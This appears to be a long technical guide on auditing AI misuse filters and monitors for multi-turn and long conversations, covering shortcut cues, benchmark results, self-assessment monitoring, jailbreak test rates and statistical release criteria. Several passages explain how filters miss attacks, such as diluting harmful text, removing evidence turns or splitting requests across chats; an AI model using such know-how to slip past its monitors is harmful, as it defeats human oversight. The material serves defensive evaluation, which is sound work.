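| Cue | How it can come to predict harm | Pair of conversations that tests it |
|---|---|---|
| Turn count | Recorded attacks run for many turns, while ordinary questions end after one or two | The same text in 10 messages and in 40 |
| Earlier refusal | Attackers carry on after a refusal, while ordinary users seldom get one | A harmless conversation with and without a mistaken refusal near the start |
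| Topic of the first turn | Harmful conversations all open with chemistry, and harmless ones with anything | The same later turns after two different openings |
| Harm always in the last turn | The data generator stops as soon as the assistant gives harmful help | The same conversation with a harmless exchange added at the end or at the start |
| Style of the writer | One language model wrote the harmful user turns and another wrote the harmless ones | The same user turns before and after another model rewords them |

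A refusal can also predict the harmless label. If a conversation in the dataset counts as harmful only when the assistant helps, refusals will probably be more common in the harmless conversations.

If a filter scores a conversation as it grows but is trained on labels that describe the finished conversation, it can learn to rely more on the first topic. Cunningham and colleagues consider two exchanges that open with the same harmless text, only one of which later turns harmful. Ordinary training pushes the score for the shared opening towards 50%, although nothing in it is harmful. If the openings differ, the filter can reduce its training error by learning which openings tend to come before harm.

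Their remedy gives more weight in training to the points where the probe is most confident of harm. With $\bar z_t$ as the smoothed score at token $t$, the weight is

$$w_t=\frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_{t'}e^{\bar z_{t'}/\tau}}$$

The paper sets $\tau$ to 1, so a harmless opening token with a score of −4 gets about 1/3,000 the weight of a harmful token with a score of +4. The probe can therefore score the opening as harmless with almost no increase in loss, even though the whole exchange is labeled harmful. A confident false alarm in a harmless exchange still gets a high weight, so training discourages it.

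### A benchmark that marks the decisive turns

Most conversation datasets give each conversation a single label without marking the turns that justify it. Subramanian and colleagues built MTAG-Bench to supply that information. Its main part has 1,217 unsafe conversations and 1,217 harmless ones, with an average of 17.6 turns per conversation. A conversation counts as unsafe if the assistant goes along with a harmful aim.

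For 1,032 of these conversations, a language model wrote each user message in response to the previous reply from the target model, which played the assistant. Each unsafe conversation is paired with a harmless one that has the same scenario and setup. For the other 1,402, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 wrote all the user messages in advance. These conversations come in harmful and harmless pairs with the same number of user turns, so a filter can't use turn count to tell the two apart.

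To find the decisive turns, the researchers replaced one user turn with a neutral message, such as a request to summarise the discussion so far. They kept the other user turns and had the target model write its replies again. If the unsafe score given by a judge model fell by at least 0.40, they counted the turn as strong evidence. They discarded any test in which rerunning the conversation without the replacement did not reproduce the original exactly.

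A request for a summary might disrupt any conversation, so some of the drop in score could come from the interruption. The researchers also replaced neutral passages as controls, but they kept only the controls that had little effect, so these can't show how often replacing a neutral passage lowers the score.

They then trained MTAG-Probe to detect unsafe conversations and mark the evidence. Despite its name, it is a fine-tuned encoder and doesn't use the monitored model's activations. The table compares it with two language models on 250 test conversations.

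| Method | F1 on evidence turns | Top-ranked turn is evidence | Conversations without marked evidence where it chose a turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTAG-Probe | 63.6 | 85.0% | 28.7% |
| Safety judge | 39.5 | 83.0% | 94.7% |
| The model that gave the unsafe reply | 35.6 | 59.0% | 99.3% |

The safety judge ranked turns nearly as well as MTAG-Probe but found evidence almost everywhere. The researchers asked both language models to identify evidence, which may have led them to report some even where there was none. An auditor who asks a language model why a filter flagged a conversation should also ask it the same question about conversations the filter passed.

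### What happens when the evidence goes

In another test, the researchers deleted 15% of the user's words from each of 182 unsafe test conversations, left the assistant's replies unchanged, and ran MTAG-Probe again.

| Words deleted | Verdicts that changed from unsafe to safe |
|---|---|
| Those MTAG-Probe ranked highest | 48.4% |
| Random passages in the turns it chose | 44.0% |
| Those it ranked highest, sparing the final request | 35.7% |
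| Random words from the whole conversation | 11.2% |
| Words from the final request only | 2.2% |
| Words ranked by a list of alarming terms | 1.1% |

The choice of turn mattered much more than the choice of words within it. The 2.2% figure suggests that the model doesn't depend on the last request alone, although a harmful final reply may have kept the verdict at "unsafe" after the request was removed. Alarming words had little influence, which makes sense because the dataset's paired harmful and harmless examples share much of their vocabulary.

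When the target model wrote new replies after the deletion, 84.3% of the unsafe final replies became safe. Random deletion made 49.5% of them safe, so a large part of the change did not depend on knowing which text was the evidence.

The deletions also affected other filters. Llama Guard 3 flagged 926 of 8,057 harmful conversations in a separate dataset, Geometry. Deleting the words that MTAG-Probe ranked highest reversed 50.6% of those flags, while deleting random words reversed 17.7%. For another filter, ShieldGemma, the figures were 28.7% and 15.2%. The words that MTAG-Probe ranks highest therefore have some influence on filters that weren't used to build the dataset. But the test covers only the harmful conversations that each filter caught, and each missed more than 87% of them.

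### How good the labels and the detector are

Two people read the 182 test conversations labelled unsafe, without seeing the labels. Both judged the outcome at least partly unsafe in 117, and neither did in 48. They agreed with the label in 84.2% of the conversations where a replacement had strongly lowered the unsafe score, but in only 41.9% of those where the label was based only on language models' judgement.

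MTAG-Probe's detection score partly measures agreement with the judges. The model flagged 143 of the 182 conversations, a recall of 78.6%. Only 134 of the 182 had seemed unsafe to at least one annotator, so at least nine of the model's correct answers were conversations that the judges considered unsafe but neither annotator did.

The model also didn't have to connect the turns to detect unsafe conversations well. The researchers trained a version that encoded each turn separately and combined the results only at the end. Its average precision, which summarises precision across all thresholds, was 97.5%, compared with 94.5% for the full model. These figures come from single training runs, so they don't establish which version is better. But one explicitly harmful reply may be enough to identify most of the unsafe conversations, so a high score on this benchmark is weak evidence that a filter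 recognises intent spread over several turns.

MTAG-Probe did worse on other datasets. It caught 45.2% of the harmful Geometry conversations and 16.8% of the attacks in MHJ, a set of multi-turn attacks written by people. Llama Guard caught 35.2% of the MHJ attacks. MTAG-Probe may have learned the style of the synthetic conversations, but these tests also left out the assistant's final reply, so it had less information. Rewording the user turns in MTAG-Bench lowered MTAG-Probe's F1 on evidence turns from 61.9 to 46.9.

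Subramanian and colleagues acknowledge that synthetic conversations can't reproduce the full range of real ones. Their method also marks evidence only in user turns, so it can't identify an earlier assistant reply or a retrieved document as the cause.

### Adapting the three checks

The auditor should count conversations, not turns. A conversation's twins and partial copies must stay with it, either all in the training data or all in the test data. Useful statistics include the number of turns per speaker, the number of refusals before the final reply, the first topic, the position of the first harmful reply, and which model wrote each side.

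Partial-input baselines also work well for conversations of many turns. The auditor can train separate classifiers on the first user turn alone, the last exchange alone, everything except the last exchange, and all the turns in shuffled order. If harmful and harmless twins share an opening, the classifier that receives only the first turn should do no better than guessing. If shuffling the turns doesn't lower accuracy, the dataset doesn't test whether a filter uses their order.

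When an auditor edits a user's message to test a cue, the assistant's later replies may no longer fit it. It is usually better to keep those replies anyway, because the filter's input then differs only where the auditor changed it. A control edit of the same size in an unimportant turn shows how much the mismatch itself affects the filter's output.

New replies make the conversation coherent but can change the correct label, so someone has to label the conversation again. New replies can change the outcome even without an edit. When Subramanian and colleagues replayed the 182 unsafe test conversations, one set of judges rated 99 of the final replies unsafe, and another judge rated 51 unsafe.

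Attribution by whole message, suggested earlier for long inputs, also suits conversations. Subramanian and colleagues tested a simple version that hides one user turn at a time. In 70.9% of the 117 conversations that both annotators judged unsafe, this method picked at least one turn that each annotator considered essential. MTAG-Probe did so in 99.1% of them, and random choice in 34.8%.

Still, the simple method measures the filter under audit, while a separate attribution model's results also depend on how that model was trained. Auditors are often looking for cases where the filter relies on different turns from the ones annotators chose. If annotators point to turn 12 but the filter's score depends mostly on a refusal at turn 4, the auditor can edit the refusal to test whether it is a shortcut.

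### A test grid for turns, length and place

In real conversations, turn count, total length and the position of the decisive turn tend to change together. To separate their effects, the auditor places each of 100 self-contained harmful exchanges in conversations that cover every combination of turn count (10 or 40), total length (4,000 or 16,000 tokens) and position (near the start, in the middle or at the end). This gives 12 versions of each exchange. Each version has a harmless twin, in which a harmless exchange on the same topic and of similar length replaces the harmful one.

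The filter scores each finished conversation once, at the threshold planned for release. These results are invented:

| Turns | Tokens | Harmful flagged, early | Harmful flagged, middle | Harmful flagged, last | Harmless twins flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4,000 | 88% | 86% | 90% | 2% |
| 40 | 4,000 | 92% | 90% | 93% | 9% |
| 10 | 16,000 | 63% | 55% | 88% | 2% |
| 40 | 16,000 | 72% | 65% | 91% | 10% |

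At 4,000 tokens, going from 10 turns to 40 raises recall slightly and raises false positives from 2% to 9%, or from 6 to 27 of the 300 harmless twins in each row. The filter seems to treat many turns as a sign of harm. Repeated scoring can't explain the rise, because the filter scored each conversation only once. Without the twins, the team might have concluded that the filter was better at conversations with many turns.

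Lengthening a 10-turn conversation from 4,000 tokens to 16,000 lowers recall from 88% to 63% when the harmful exchange comes early, but only from 90% to 88% when it comes last. This suggests that later text weakens the influence of earlier text. If the filter were treating all long texts as harmless, recall should have dropped sharply in both cases.

Turn count and length are constant within each row, so the differences come from the exchange's position in the conversation. Position has little effect in short conversations but a large effect in long ones, which a test at only one length would have missed.

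Message length remains a confound, because total length is turn count multiplied by average message length. At 4,000 tokens, messages average about 100 tokens in the 40-turn conversations and about 400 in the 10-turn ones, so short messages could have caused the extra false positives. The last row helps rule that out, since its messages also average 400 tokens and its false positive rate is 10%. Greater length made no difference at 10 turns, so turn count is the simplest explanation.

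Conversations whose intent emerges over several turns need their own grid. The auditor can add harmless exchanges before, inside or after the sequence, but can't move the decisive turn ahead of the turns that give it meaning. A person should then check that the later messages still refer to the right things.

### Reading the reply together with the request

Anthropic's earlier Constitutional Classifiers used one filter for the prompt and another that read only the reply. A reply can look harmless without its prompt, so Cunningham and colleagues replaced the two filters with an exchange classifier. This classifier first assesses the prompt, then reads each batch of tokens in the reply, along with the preceding context, as the model generates it.

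| System | Share of real traffic refused | Computing cost relative to the old system |
|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply filters | 0.073% | 100% |
| Exchange classifier | 0.038% | 150% |
| Two exchange classifiers in a cascade | 0.036% | 27.8% |
| Probe followed by an exchange classifier | 0.050% | 3.5% |

These are flag rates, and measuring false positive rates would require labeling the traffic. But false flags can't outnumber all flags, so if nearly all the traffic is harmless, the last system's false positive rate is at most about 0.05% per query. At that rate, it would wrongly flag at most about 1.25% of harmless conversations of 25 queries. The rate may be higher for some users, since the probe, tested separately, flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the small fine-tuned classifier did.

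The paper compares its final refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% that an earlier paper reported for the previous generation. But its own version of the old design refused only 0.073%, so the new design accounts for much less of the drop than that comparison suggests. The researchers had set both the old design and the exchange classifier to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, but on real traffic one refused nearly twice as much as the other. A threshold chosen on public conversations therefore needs to be checked on the product's own conversations.

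The evidence suggests but does not establish that context makes the filter harder to defeat. Paid testers found 13 serious weaknesses in about 695,000 queries to the old design and 2 in about 226,000 queries to the exchange classifier. If both designs had the same underlying rate of serious weaknesses per query, a result at least this favourable to the exchange classifier would occur about a quarter of the time.

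### Claude's assessment of its own conversations

*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that Anthropic has used since June 2026. After each reply, it adds a short instruction asking Claude to assess the conversation. Claude records whether there was a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm it involved, how urgently a person should review the conversation and whether Claude refused, then gives a one-sentence reason. Recording the request and the refusal separately makes clear whose behaviour each label describes.

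The system reuses the computation the model has already done to reply, whereas a separate guard model would have to read the whole conversation again. According to Business Today, the assessments are used for offline review and don't block anything.

Zhang and colleagues report that self-assessment on Claude Fable 5, with false positives held to 1%, caught 78% of the conversations that a stronger prompted classifier had flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones. If one conversation in 1,000 is harmful and these rates hold, a million conversations would produce about 780 correct flags and 9,990 false ones. With that many false flags, the filter would be unusable for blocking, but a review team can start with the high-priority cases. If the 1% applies to each assessment rather than each conversation, false flags would also accumulate with every reply.

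A Chinese press report, 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), adds that the system groups flags by organisation every night and refers accounts with several high-priority flags in one day to the safety team. A single false flag therefore matters less, but repeated errors on one customer's subject matter could still add up.

Anthropic has also used hierarchical summarization to monitor Claude when it operates a computer. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, by Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, presents this as early research. If a filter reads summaries, the auditor should check that they include the turn that determines the correct label.

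### When the reference is another classifier

The 78% measures agreement with another classifier, so it isn't recall on harmful conversations. Suppose the reference classifier catches a share $R$ of them, and self-assessment catches 78% of those and an unknown share $c$ of the rest. Its actual recall is

$$0.78R+c(1-R)$$

If $R$ is 60%, the recall could be anywhere from 47% to 87%. A harmful conversation that only self-assessment catches would count as a false positive, because the reference did not flag it.

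A classifier trained on another model's labels can also learn that model's shortcuts. 凤凰网 reports that a stronger teacher model, Claude Mythos Preview, wrote the example assessments for the first stage of training, and that the second stage rewarded Claude for giving priority scores close to the teacher's. If the teacher treated an early refusal as a sign of harm, Claude could learn to do the same. Testing Claude against a reference classifier with the same shortcut would then count their shared mistakes as correct.

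In a test from the same account, the developers removed all fraud examples from the training data, and recall on fraud stayed above 80%. That makes it unlikely that Claude had only memorised the vocabulary of each kind of harm, but it could still have relied on a cue common to every category, such as turn count.

A classifier trained on another's scores doesn't necessarily make the same errors. Cunningham and colleagues trained their probe on scores from a larger classifier. On attempted attacks, the probe's scores correlated less with those of a small fine-tuned classifier than the scores of two fine-tuned classifiers correlated with each other. Even so, Help Net Security's *Google study finds LLMs are embedded at every stage of abuse detection* (2026) reports that language models are biased as labellers, some flagging too little abuse and others too much, and that checks against human labels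 remain necessary.

The people who do that checking should not see either classifier's verdict, and their sample must include conversations that both classifiers passed. If one in 1,000 of those is harmful, a random sample of 1,000 will contain only about one harmful conversation. The team can also run both classifiers on conversations from the test grid, whose labels it already knows. If both miss the same early requests in 16,000-token conversations, their agreement on real traffic is no evidence that either would catch such requests there.

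## Deciding whether the filter is ready for release

The checks described so far produce dozens of results, and few filters will do well on all of them. If a team waits for the results before deciding which ones matter, it will find reasons to excuse the bad ones. Before testing, the team should write down the limits that the results must meet, based on what happens when the filter flags something. A filter that blocks users needs a lower false positive rate than one that sends conversations to reviewers.

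### An order of work

Quick checks should come first, because a failure there can make the slower tests pointless. The times below are rough guesses for a small team that already has a trained filter and access to its data.

| Check | Rough cost | Result that should stop the release |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the filter's input limit with the lengths the product sends | An hour | The filter drops text that no other safeguard reads |
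| Have two people label 200 conversations from the written policy | Two days | They disagree too often for the error rates to mean anything |
| Train a metadata-only classifier on the training data | One day | It scores close to the filter, and nobody has yet tested the filter with those cues changed |
| Run the reversed-length, moved-passage and counterfactual tests | One to two weeks, mostly checking labels | Recall or the false positive rate crosses its limit when a cue changes |
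| Inspect attributions or sparse features | A few days | None by itself, but any new cue needs a counterfactual test |
| Test long documents and conversations slice by slice | Several weeks, mostly collecting and labelling | The results don't support the limit for a slice the product will serve |
| Run the filter silently on live traffic | Two to four weeks | It flags more than users or reviewers can tolerate |

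### How many examples a slice needs

Suppose a filter flags none of the $n$ harmless conversations in a slice. Its true false positive rate $p$ could still be above zero. If errors are independent, the chance of seeing no false alarm is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ that makes this chance 5%:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

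To support a claim that the false-alarm rate is below 0.1%, a team needs 3,000 harmless conversations with no false alarms. If it finds one false alarm, it needs about 4,700 conversations, and if it finds two, it needs about 6,300.

A good filter can easily fail the 3,000-conversation test. If its true false-alarm rate is 0.05%, half the limit, it has only a 22% chance of finishing without a false alarm. To give that filter an 80% chance of passing, the team needs to test about 19,500 conversations and allow up to 12 false alarms.

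The test suite in the Gemini study covered different kinds of input unevenly. The counts below come from Kramár and colleagues, except the last, which is inferred from the gaps between their percentages.

| Harmless test inputs | Number | Lowest rate that a perfect result could support |
|---|---|---|
| Short prompts | 33,132 | Below 0.009% |
| Long prompts | 812 | Below 0.37% |
| Conversations | About 61 | Below 4.8% |

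Even a probe that made no mistakes on the 61 conversations might wrongly flag one harmless conversation in 21.

These bounds also assume that the conversations are independent, so it is safer to sample one per account.

Recall limits are usually looser, so harmful slices can be smaller. If a filter catches all 29 harmful conversations in a slice, its recall is above 90% with 95% confidence. If it catches all 59 in a larger slice, its recall is above 95% with the same confidence. Catching 18 of 20 gives a 95% confidence interval of 68% to 99%, while catching 180 of 200 narrows it to 85% to 94%. Twenty examples are enough to show a large drop in recall like WildGuard's on long inputs, but too few to distinguish 90% recall from 80%.

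### Crossing length, turn count and topic

The number of conversations needed grows quickly when a team wants to test combinations. Four length bands, three ranges of turn count and eight topics make 96 combinations, so at 3,000 harmless conversations each, the team would need 288,000.

The team needs fewer conversations if it sets strict limits for single properties and looser ones for combinations. Suppose it collects 24,000 harmless conversations, spread evenly over the 96 combinations. Each conversation counts towards its length band, its turn range and its topic.

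| Slice | Conversations in each | Lowest rate that a perfect result could support |
|---|---|---|
| One turn range | 8,000 | Below 0.04% |
| One length band | 6,000 | Below 0.05% |
| One topic | 3,000 | Below 0.1% |
| One length band and turn range | 2,000 | Below 0.15% |
| One combination of all three | 250 | Below 1.2% |

This design could still miss a shortcut that affects only long chemistry conversations with many turns. If the data check suggested such a shortcut, the team should collect extra conversations of that kind.

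The team should choose its slices before it runs the filter because, as with the words in the data check, the more slices it compares, the more will look bad by chance. A slice is worth including if its examples contain a cue that predicted the label in the training data, are close to the filter's input limit in length, or come from a kind of conversation that is common in the product.

Whether the filter is ready also depends on the expected misuse. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), which covers filters meant to block help with weapons of mass destruction, assumes that an attacker would need dozens of queries over weeks or months. A test suite based on that assumption needs both conversations with dozens of turns and sets of shorter conversations from the same account, since the attacker can start a new chat at any time.

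### Inconclusive results

Suppose the limit is 0.5% and the slice contains 1,000 harmless conversations. The filter passes if it raises at most one false alarm, because the 95% upper bound is then below the limit. It fails if it raises ten or more, because the 95% lower bound is then above the limit. With two to nine false alarms, the limit falls between the two bounds and the result is inconclusive.

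If the result for a slice is open, the team should treat the slice as unsupported until it has more data, even under time pressure, rather than count the result as a pass. It should decide in advance how many conversations to add. If it keeps adding small batches and stops at the first pass, a bad filter has many chances to pass by luck.

### What the base rate does to a good filter

Precision is the share of flagged conversations that are really harmful. It depends on recall $r$, the false positive rate $f$ and the base rate $\pi$, which is the share of all conversations that are harmful:

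$$\text{precision}=\frac{r\pi}{r\pi+f(1-\pi)}$$

The table assumes 90% recall and a million conversations.

| Harmful conversations | False positive rate | Correct flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 90 | 1,000 | 8.3% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 900 | 9,990 | 8.3% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.009% | 90 | 90 | 50% |

The first row could describe a filter's performance on short conversations, and the second row its performance on long ones, where more than 99% of its flags would be wrong. If harm is ten times as common in long conversations as in short ones, precision returns to about 8%, as in the third row. For half its flags to be correct at the original base rate, the filter would need a false positive rate of 0.009%. A test would need about 33,000 harmless conversations without a false alarm to support that figure.

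A base rate of one in 10,000 is realistic for some kinds of risk. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania and 0.05% show signs of suicidal thinking, and warns that such rare events are hard to measure. It also estimates that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, seven times the share of messages, so a team needs to use the same unit for the base rate and the error rates.

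Security researchers have known about the base-rate problem since at least 2000, when Stefan Axelsson described it for intrusion detection. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, argues that people still don't have a clear idea of how low a false alarm rate has to be. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) describes a classifier for malicious computer commands that raised far more false alarms than its developers expected. They later traced this to the base rate, and preferred to have analysts sort through the alarms rather than risk missing more attacks.

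That can be a reasonable choice for a review queue. At five minutes per flag, reviewers would need about 91 hours for the flags in the first row of the table and about 840 hours for those in the second. For a filter that blocks users, the false positive rate measures the damage better than precision does, because it is the share of harmless conversations that the filter interrupts.

An overall false positive rate can hide the difference between the first two rows. If long conversations make up 5% of harmless traffic, they would produce about a third of all false alarms, but the overall rate would be 0.145%, which doesn't look much worse than 0.1%.

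### Test data from a different source

A threshold chosen on data from the same source as the training set can depend on the same cues as the filter. Kramár and colleagues tried to avoid this when they collected ordinary harmless prompts. They took their training prompts from one Google product and their validation and test prompts from another. They also used only prompts unrelated to coding for validation and only coding prompts for the final test, so that they wouldn't choose thresholds on the same kind of data they would test on.

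They also had to remove overlap between the training and test data that a search for identical texts would miss. They had 2,147 long attack prompts, each made by adding code to a short harmful request. In 1,711 of them (about 80%), the short request matched one used to train the probes, so they excluded those prompts and kept the other 436.

The source of the harmless data also determines what a false positive limit means. Cisco has released code that sets a detector's threshold to a chosen false positive rate using only the detector's scores on harmless data. This is convenient because harmless data is plentiful, but the rate holds only for traffic with a mix of lengths and topics similar to that of the harmless data.

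Difficult test cases should be scored separately. OpenAI chooses many of its pre-release test conversations because they are likely to cause failures, and says that the error rates on them don't represent ordinary traffic. A team that put the false positive rate from a set of hard negatives into the precision formula would badly overestimate the number of false flags.

### What a silent trial adds

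In a silent trial, the filter scores real conversations but doesn't block anything. This gives the team harmless inputs that no test writer would invent, in the proportions users send them. It also shows how many flags reviewers would receive each day. The 0.05% flag rate mentioned earlier comes from a silent trial by Cunningham and colleagues.

The trial has to be large. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) reports that an earlier version of Anthropic's filters raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 randomly chosen conversations. That is a net increase of about 19 refused conversations, so the true figure could plausibly be from 0.23 to 0.59 points. If 2% of such a sample ran past 40 turns, it would contain only 100 long conversations. Even if the filter raised no false alarms in those 100, the upper bound on its false-alarm rate for long conversations would be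 3%.

The team learns much less about misses from a silent trial. If one conversation in 10,000 is harmful and the filter has 90% recall, it passes only ten harmful conversations in a million, so a reviewer reading passed conversations at random would have to read about 100,000 to find one. The team can improve the odds by sampling more heavily just below the threshold, but this won't find attacks that the filter scores as clearly harmless, as happens with dilution. The team still needs constructed harmful conversations to measure recall.

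The team can run some of those constructed conversations through the live system during the trial. If the scores differ from those in offline tests, the product may be cutting the text, dropping earlier turns or labelling the speakers differently.

Users don't know about a silent filter, so they don't react to it. Once it starts blocking, some will reword harmless questions, and attackers will look for wording that gets through. The team should therefore keep measuring after release. To estimate how many conversations the silent filter would have blocked, the team should count only the first flag in each, because a real block would have changed or ended the rest of the conversation.

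### After finding a shortcut

The right repair depends on what caused the failure.

| Finding | Repair to try first | New problem to look for |
|---|---|---|
| The filter relies on a word, style or mark from one source | Add counterexamples from several other sources | More false alarms or misses on nearby topics |
| The filter treats length or turn count as evidence | Match harmful and harmless training examples on it | Too few examples left, or the opposite bias |
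| Harmless text dilutes the harmful passage | Change how the filter combines scores, or scan the text in chunks | False alarms on long harmless texts |
| No repair works in time | Restrict use to the slices that passed | Users who get around the restriction |

The team could restrict the release by capping the length of conversations, sending long ones to a slower filter, or switching off a risky feature in them. If a filter passes its tests up to 4,000 tokens and fails at 16,000, the team can release it for conversations of up to 4,000 tokens and use another safeguard for longer ones. The team then has to test the handover between the two, since a user could split a long request into several short chats.

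After any repair, the team should rerun the whole suite, because retraining can change results unrelated to the original fault. Anthropic, for example, trained a classifier on variations of jailbreaks from the first half of a collection of attacks, then tested it on the second half. Successful attacks fell from 11% to 0.53%, but false positives on a set of graduate-level biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%, probably because the new classifier blocked more biology in general. A team that reran only the jailbreak test would have missed the rise in false positives.

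Automated tests can be quick to rerun. Anthropic took 30 to 40 minutes to create the new classifier and one to two hours to evaluate it, although deploying it could take days. Most of the effort goes into collecting and labelling the conversations, which the team can reuse.

Reusing a test gradually weakens it. If a team tries ten useless repairs and each has a 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. Developers who have read the failures may also write counterexamples that closely resemble the test cases, so the filter improves on the test without losing the shortcut. The team should keep one set of conversations hidden from the developers and use it to test only the version it intends to release.

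### What developers publish

In its 2025 safeguards report, Anthropic publicly makes the case for releasing a set of filters, with sensitive details removed. Anthropic says a precise numerical target for how well the filters should resist attack is hard to set, so it uses a qualitative standard. The filters must put significant obstacles in the way of the most likely routes to harm. Anthropic had a target for the false positive rate, but the public version doesn't give the number.

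In the report's tests, the filters blocked 64.6% of the questions or answers in WMDP and 72.3% in VCT, two public tests of dangerous knowledge. Anthropic didn't expect to block everything in them, because both leave out the most hazardous questions. The filters also blocked everything from an internal trial in which people planned an attack. They caught 98.3% of the successful attacks collected from outside testers, compared with 93.1% for an older system that had withstood thousands of hours of attempted jailbreaks. A team that can't justify an absolute release criterion can still use a comparison with a well-tested predecessor.

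The filters also blocked 99.7% of 10,000 jailbreak attempts. Anthropic made these by applying known jailbreaks to 25 biology questions, so the test covered far more kinds of jailbreaks than kinds of harmful questions. Even if the filters had blocked every version of all 25 questions, we could say with 95% confidence only that they would do the same for at least 89% of similar questions.

All these results are grouped by test set, not by length or turn count, although the report expects attackers to need dozens of queries. Anthropic gives no error rates in its 2026 description of Claude Fable 5's cybersecurity filters, but it does publish detailed lists of what they should block and allow, from ransomware to routine log analysis. An outside auditor could use those lists to label test conversations, which is harder with only a general policy.

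OpenAI has disclosed more about long conversations, but mainly about how ChatGPT replies in them. In 2025, it listed them among the areas where its safeguards needed strengthening. Later that year, it reported that its latest models were over 95% reliable on a new set of difficult long conversations about self-harm and suicide. That figure measures the models' replies, so it doesn't show how often a filter would catch such conversations. OpenAI also didn't give the number of conversations or their minimum length in the text of the announcement. In 2026, it described further work on risks that become clear only over several messages. The work covers self-harm and harm to others, and OpenAI says it may look at biology and cybersecurity later.

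The Gemini study by Kramár and colleagues comes closest to a useful breakdown, with separate error rates for long prompts and conversations, but it doesn't set limits a probe must meet before release. Anyone buying or reviewing a filter can ask its developer how many harmful and harmless conversations it tested in each range of length and turn count, and how many of them the filter got wrong.
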